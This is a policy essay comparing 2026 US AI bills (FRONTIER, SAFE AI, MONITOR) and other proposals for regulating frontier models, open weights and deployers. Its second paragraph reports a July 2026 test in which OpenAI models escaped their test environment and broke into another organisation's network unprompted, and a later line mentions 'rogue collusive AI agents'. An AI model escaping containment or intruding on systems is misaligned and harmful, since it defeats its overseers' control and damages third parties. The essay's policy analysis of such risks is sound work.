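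Approval before release puts the obligation on a developer that officials can find, but the gang may use a model that no US official reviewed. Supporters of use rules can also reply that governments should make the targets harder to attack, for instance by requiring hospitals and banks to fix known security flaws quickly. Such fixes help whatever model the attacker has, but a rural clinic with four staff will be slow to make them, and better models let attackers exploit the flaws sooner.

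Sometimes no person is behind an attack. The senators' letter describes an internal test in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's network, although nobody had told them to. A ban on hacking is meant for people who intend to hack, so to cover this case a law would need to require whoever runs the model to contain it, which would amount to a rule for developers. A licence required only at release would not have covered it either, because the models were still inside the company.

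### From the June draft to three bills

Earlier proposals would have required less than the current ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, proposed a secure federal testing programme, largely to give Congress evidence for later rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broader draft bill, GAAIA, which would have overridden many state laws on AI development. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI said Congress should not pass it, but that a similar bill with narrower effects on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

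The FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the act kept the June draft's core provisions on transparency, independent audits, incident reports and emergency powers. It overrode state law in only three areas and left states free to regulate deployment. In a release from the Office of Congressman Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork".

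The question of state law stayed open through the autumn. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the Anthropic draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

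According to Targeted News Service, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a version of FRONTIER that Trahan has since revised. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

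| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Approval before a model's release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or external deployment |
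| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

MONITOR comes closest to a whitelist, because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does, though a statute would be public, unlike the White House's framework. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

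The SAFE AI Act would involve the government more deeply in companies' work. Officials would test the models, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems to describe the break-in during OpenAI's test. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep humans in charge of the work. This power, which Hashim and colleagues read as allowing a ban on fully automated AI research, has little to do with approving finished models or policing their users.

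*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Illinois could therefore keep its ban on AI therapy. But another state could add its own testing requirements for the same models, which would create the patchwork of state rules that Peters wanted to avoid.

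### Fine-tuned copies and open weights under an approval law

An approval law also has to define when an altered model needs a new approval. This is manageable for closed models because the developer makes most of the changes and runs customers' fine-tuning on its own servers. A regulator could therefore require the developer to repeat key tests after each change and to refuse suspicious fine-tuning jobs. Evaluators working inside the company, as under SAFE, would also have a good chance of noticing a retrained model before customers did.

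Officials need to decide whether to approve an open-weight model before its release, because they cannot see how others modify it afterward. Reviewers could first fine-tune the model, try to remove its safeguards, and assess the result. This would be a fairer test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. It could also lead officials to reject the most capable open models however carefully their developers had trained them, which supporters of open research would see as a ban.

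### Testing in time, and testing for the right things

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, developers may release the model. The institute concludes that such a review "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", meaning that its effectiveness depends on CAISI's ability to carry it out.

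If ten developers each released six significant versions a year, and each review took one team a month, three teams could complete 36 of the 60 reviews. If a missed deadline lets the developer go ahead, the other 24 versions would reach the public without a finished review. If approval is compulsory, they would join a queue that grows every year. Congress would have to pay for five teams or accept one of these results. Using independent organisations, as MONITOR and FRONTIER do, makes it easier to add testers, but somebody must then check that they are competent and not lenient with the companies they inspect.

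A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that no test before release can cover every tool and setting a model will be used with, including tools that do not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, similar to the rules for driving and practising medicine. The objection is sound for a hospital assistant, which may work well until somebody connects it to a new records system. It is weaker for dangerous abilities. If a model can break into a well-defended network during a test, later tools are unlikely to remove that ability, so a worrying result is more informative than a reassuring one. Continuous evaluation also requires observing the model in use, which nobody can do for a private copy.

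Hashim and colleagues, who say openly that they want strong legislation, think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is its delay. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If open models stay only several months behind closed ones, then by the time officials have to test for the abilities that worried Congress when it voted, people could already be downloading models that have them.

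### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as firms. They base this partly on insurance and financial services, where risky products change too quickly for a regulator to approve each one. A bank examiner, for example, looks at how the bank manages risk, and the bank can launch a new type of account without a new licence.

This approach avoids having to decide whether a retrained AI model is a new one, because the company has the same duties before and after retraining, including for models it uses only internally. The SAFE draft already includes something similar in its limits on the pace of development.

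The problem with the threshold is the firms it leaves out. If the law covered companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, a start-up that fine-tunes an open model for hacking would have no duties under it, and a large foreign laboratory might ignore it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer their idea as the only form of AI regulation, and they leave aside narrow systems built for specific tasks, so a small company's dosing calculator would still need something like medical-device law.

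Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* supports the same shift and would also regulate who controls data, computing power and models. Leicht objects that product rules handle trade-offs badly, because a company sued for one injury gets no credit for all the people its system helped. This is partly unfair, since the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and US courts often do the same when they decide whether a design is defective. But the objection is stronger for a general-purpose model, because its benefits may be in education while its risks are in cybersecurity, and no single product regulator is responsible for both.

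### Handing the model to the deployer

Another compromise would let developers build general-purpose models freely but require them to give a copy of the model to any company that uses it in a high-risk product. Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* argues that a company cannot properly test or improve a model that it reaches only through the developer's interface. With its own copy, the company could retrain the model to resist attacks, remove parts it doesn't need and run as many tests as it liked.

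Providers also charge for interface access by the amount of text. Suppose a dosing company asks 100,000 test questions every night, each question and its answer total 1,000 tokens, and the company pays $10 per million tokens. This costs $1,000 a night, or $365,000 a year. If the company ran its own copy of the model, it would pay for hardware and electricity instead.

The proposal suits the dosing assistant but would be dangerous for a model with strong hacking abilities. Every hospital supplier with a copy would be another place to steal it from, and many suppliers have far weaker security than the developer. Developers would also resist giving customers a file that cost so much to produce. Many might forbid high-risk uses, leaving suppliers with smaller or open-weight models. For dosing, that may be acceptable if those models pass the tests.

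### Duties that follow control

Under Buytaert's principle, each party is responsible for the decisions it controlled, whether they concern the model or its use. A clinic would be responsible for letting staff skip the pharmacist, and someone who modified the model would be responsible for removing its refusals.

Both sides could accept that much, but they would disagree about publishing a model's weights. The DeepLearning.AI article is right that the provider of an open-weight model can't control what other people do with it. A supporter of licensing would reply that the provider chose to publish the model knowing that it would lose control. Whether that choice should carry any duty depends on how dangerous the model is and whether an equivalent was already available, so a translation model should be treated differently from a model that can attack a power grid.

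Control is also hard to establish after an accident, when the developer and the modifier are likely to blame each other. The records and reference copies that Hacker and Holweg propose would help a court decide, at least if the modifier is a company that kept them.

### Mistakes and attacks

The two sides disagree largely because they have different harms in mind. Howard's examples are healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where a professional or a public body mostly wants the right answer and has something to lose by getting it wrong. HIPAA works for the same reason. Schiff writes about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and many supporters of approval worry about attackers who want to do harm and expect to get away with it.

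These concerns call for different rules, which can coexist. A pharmacist can approve every dose while federal testers check whether a new model can hack into hospitals. None of the three bills would stop a state from adding its own rules on use. The arguments about hammers and fake reviews are good reasons not to license every model, but the bills are aimed only at the most advanced ones.

A narrower dispute remains because a pharmacist and a hacker can use the same weights, so a review meant to stop the hacker also delays the pharmacist. A month's delay to a closed model does a clinic fairly little harm if its existing assistant keeps working until the new one arrives. A refusal to approve an open model, however, could last indefinitely, and it would harm hospitals that want a copy under their own control and researchers who want to study it. People who consider a catastrophic attack likely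 will accept that harm, while those who expect foreign developers to publish an equivalent anyway will see little benefit in accepting it.
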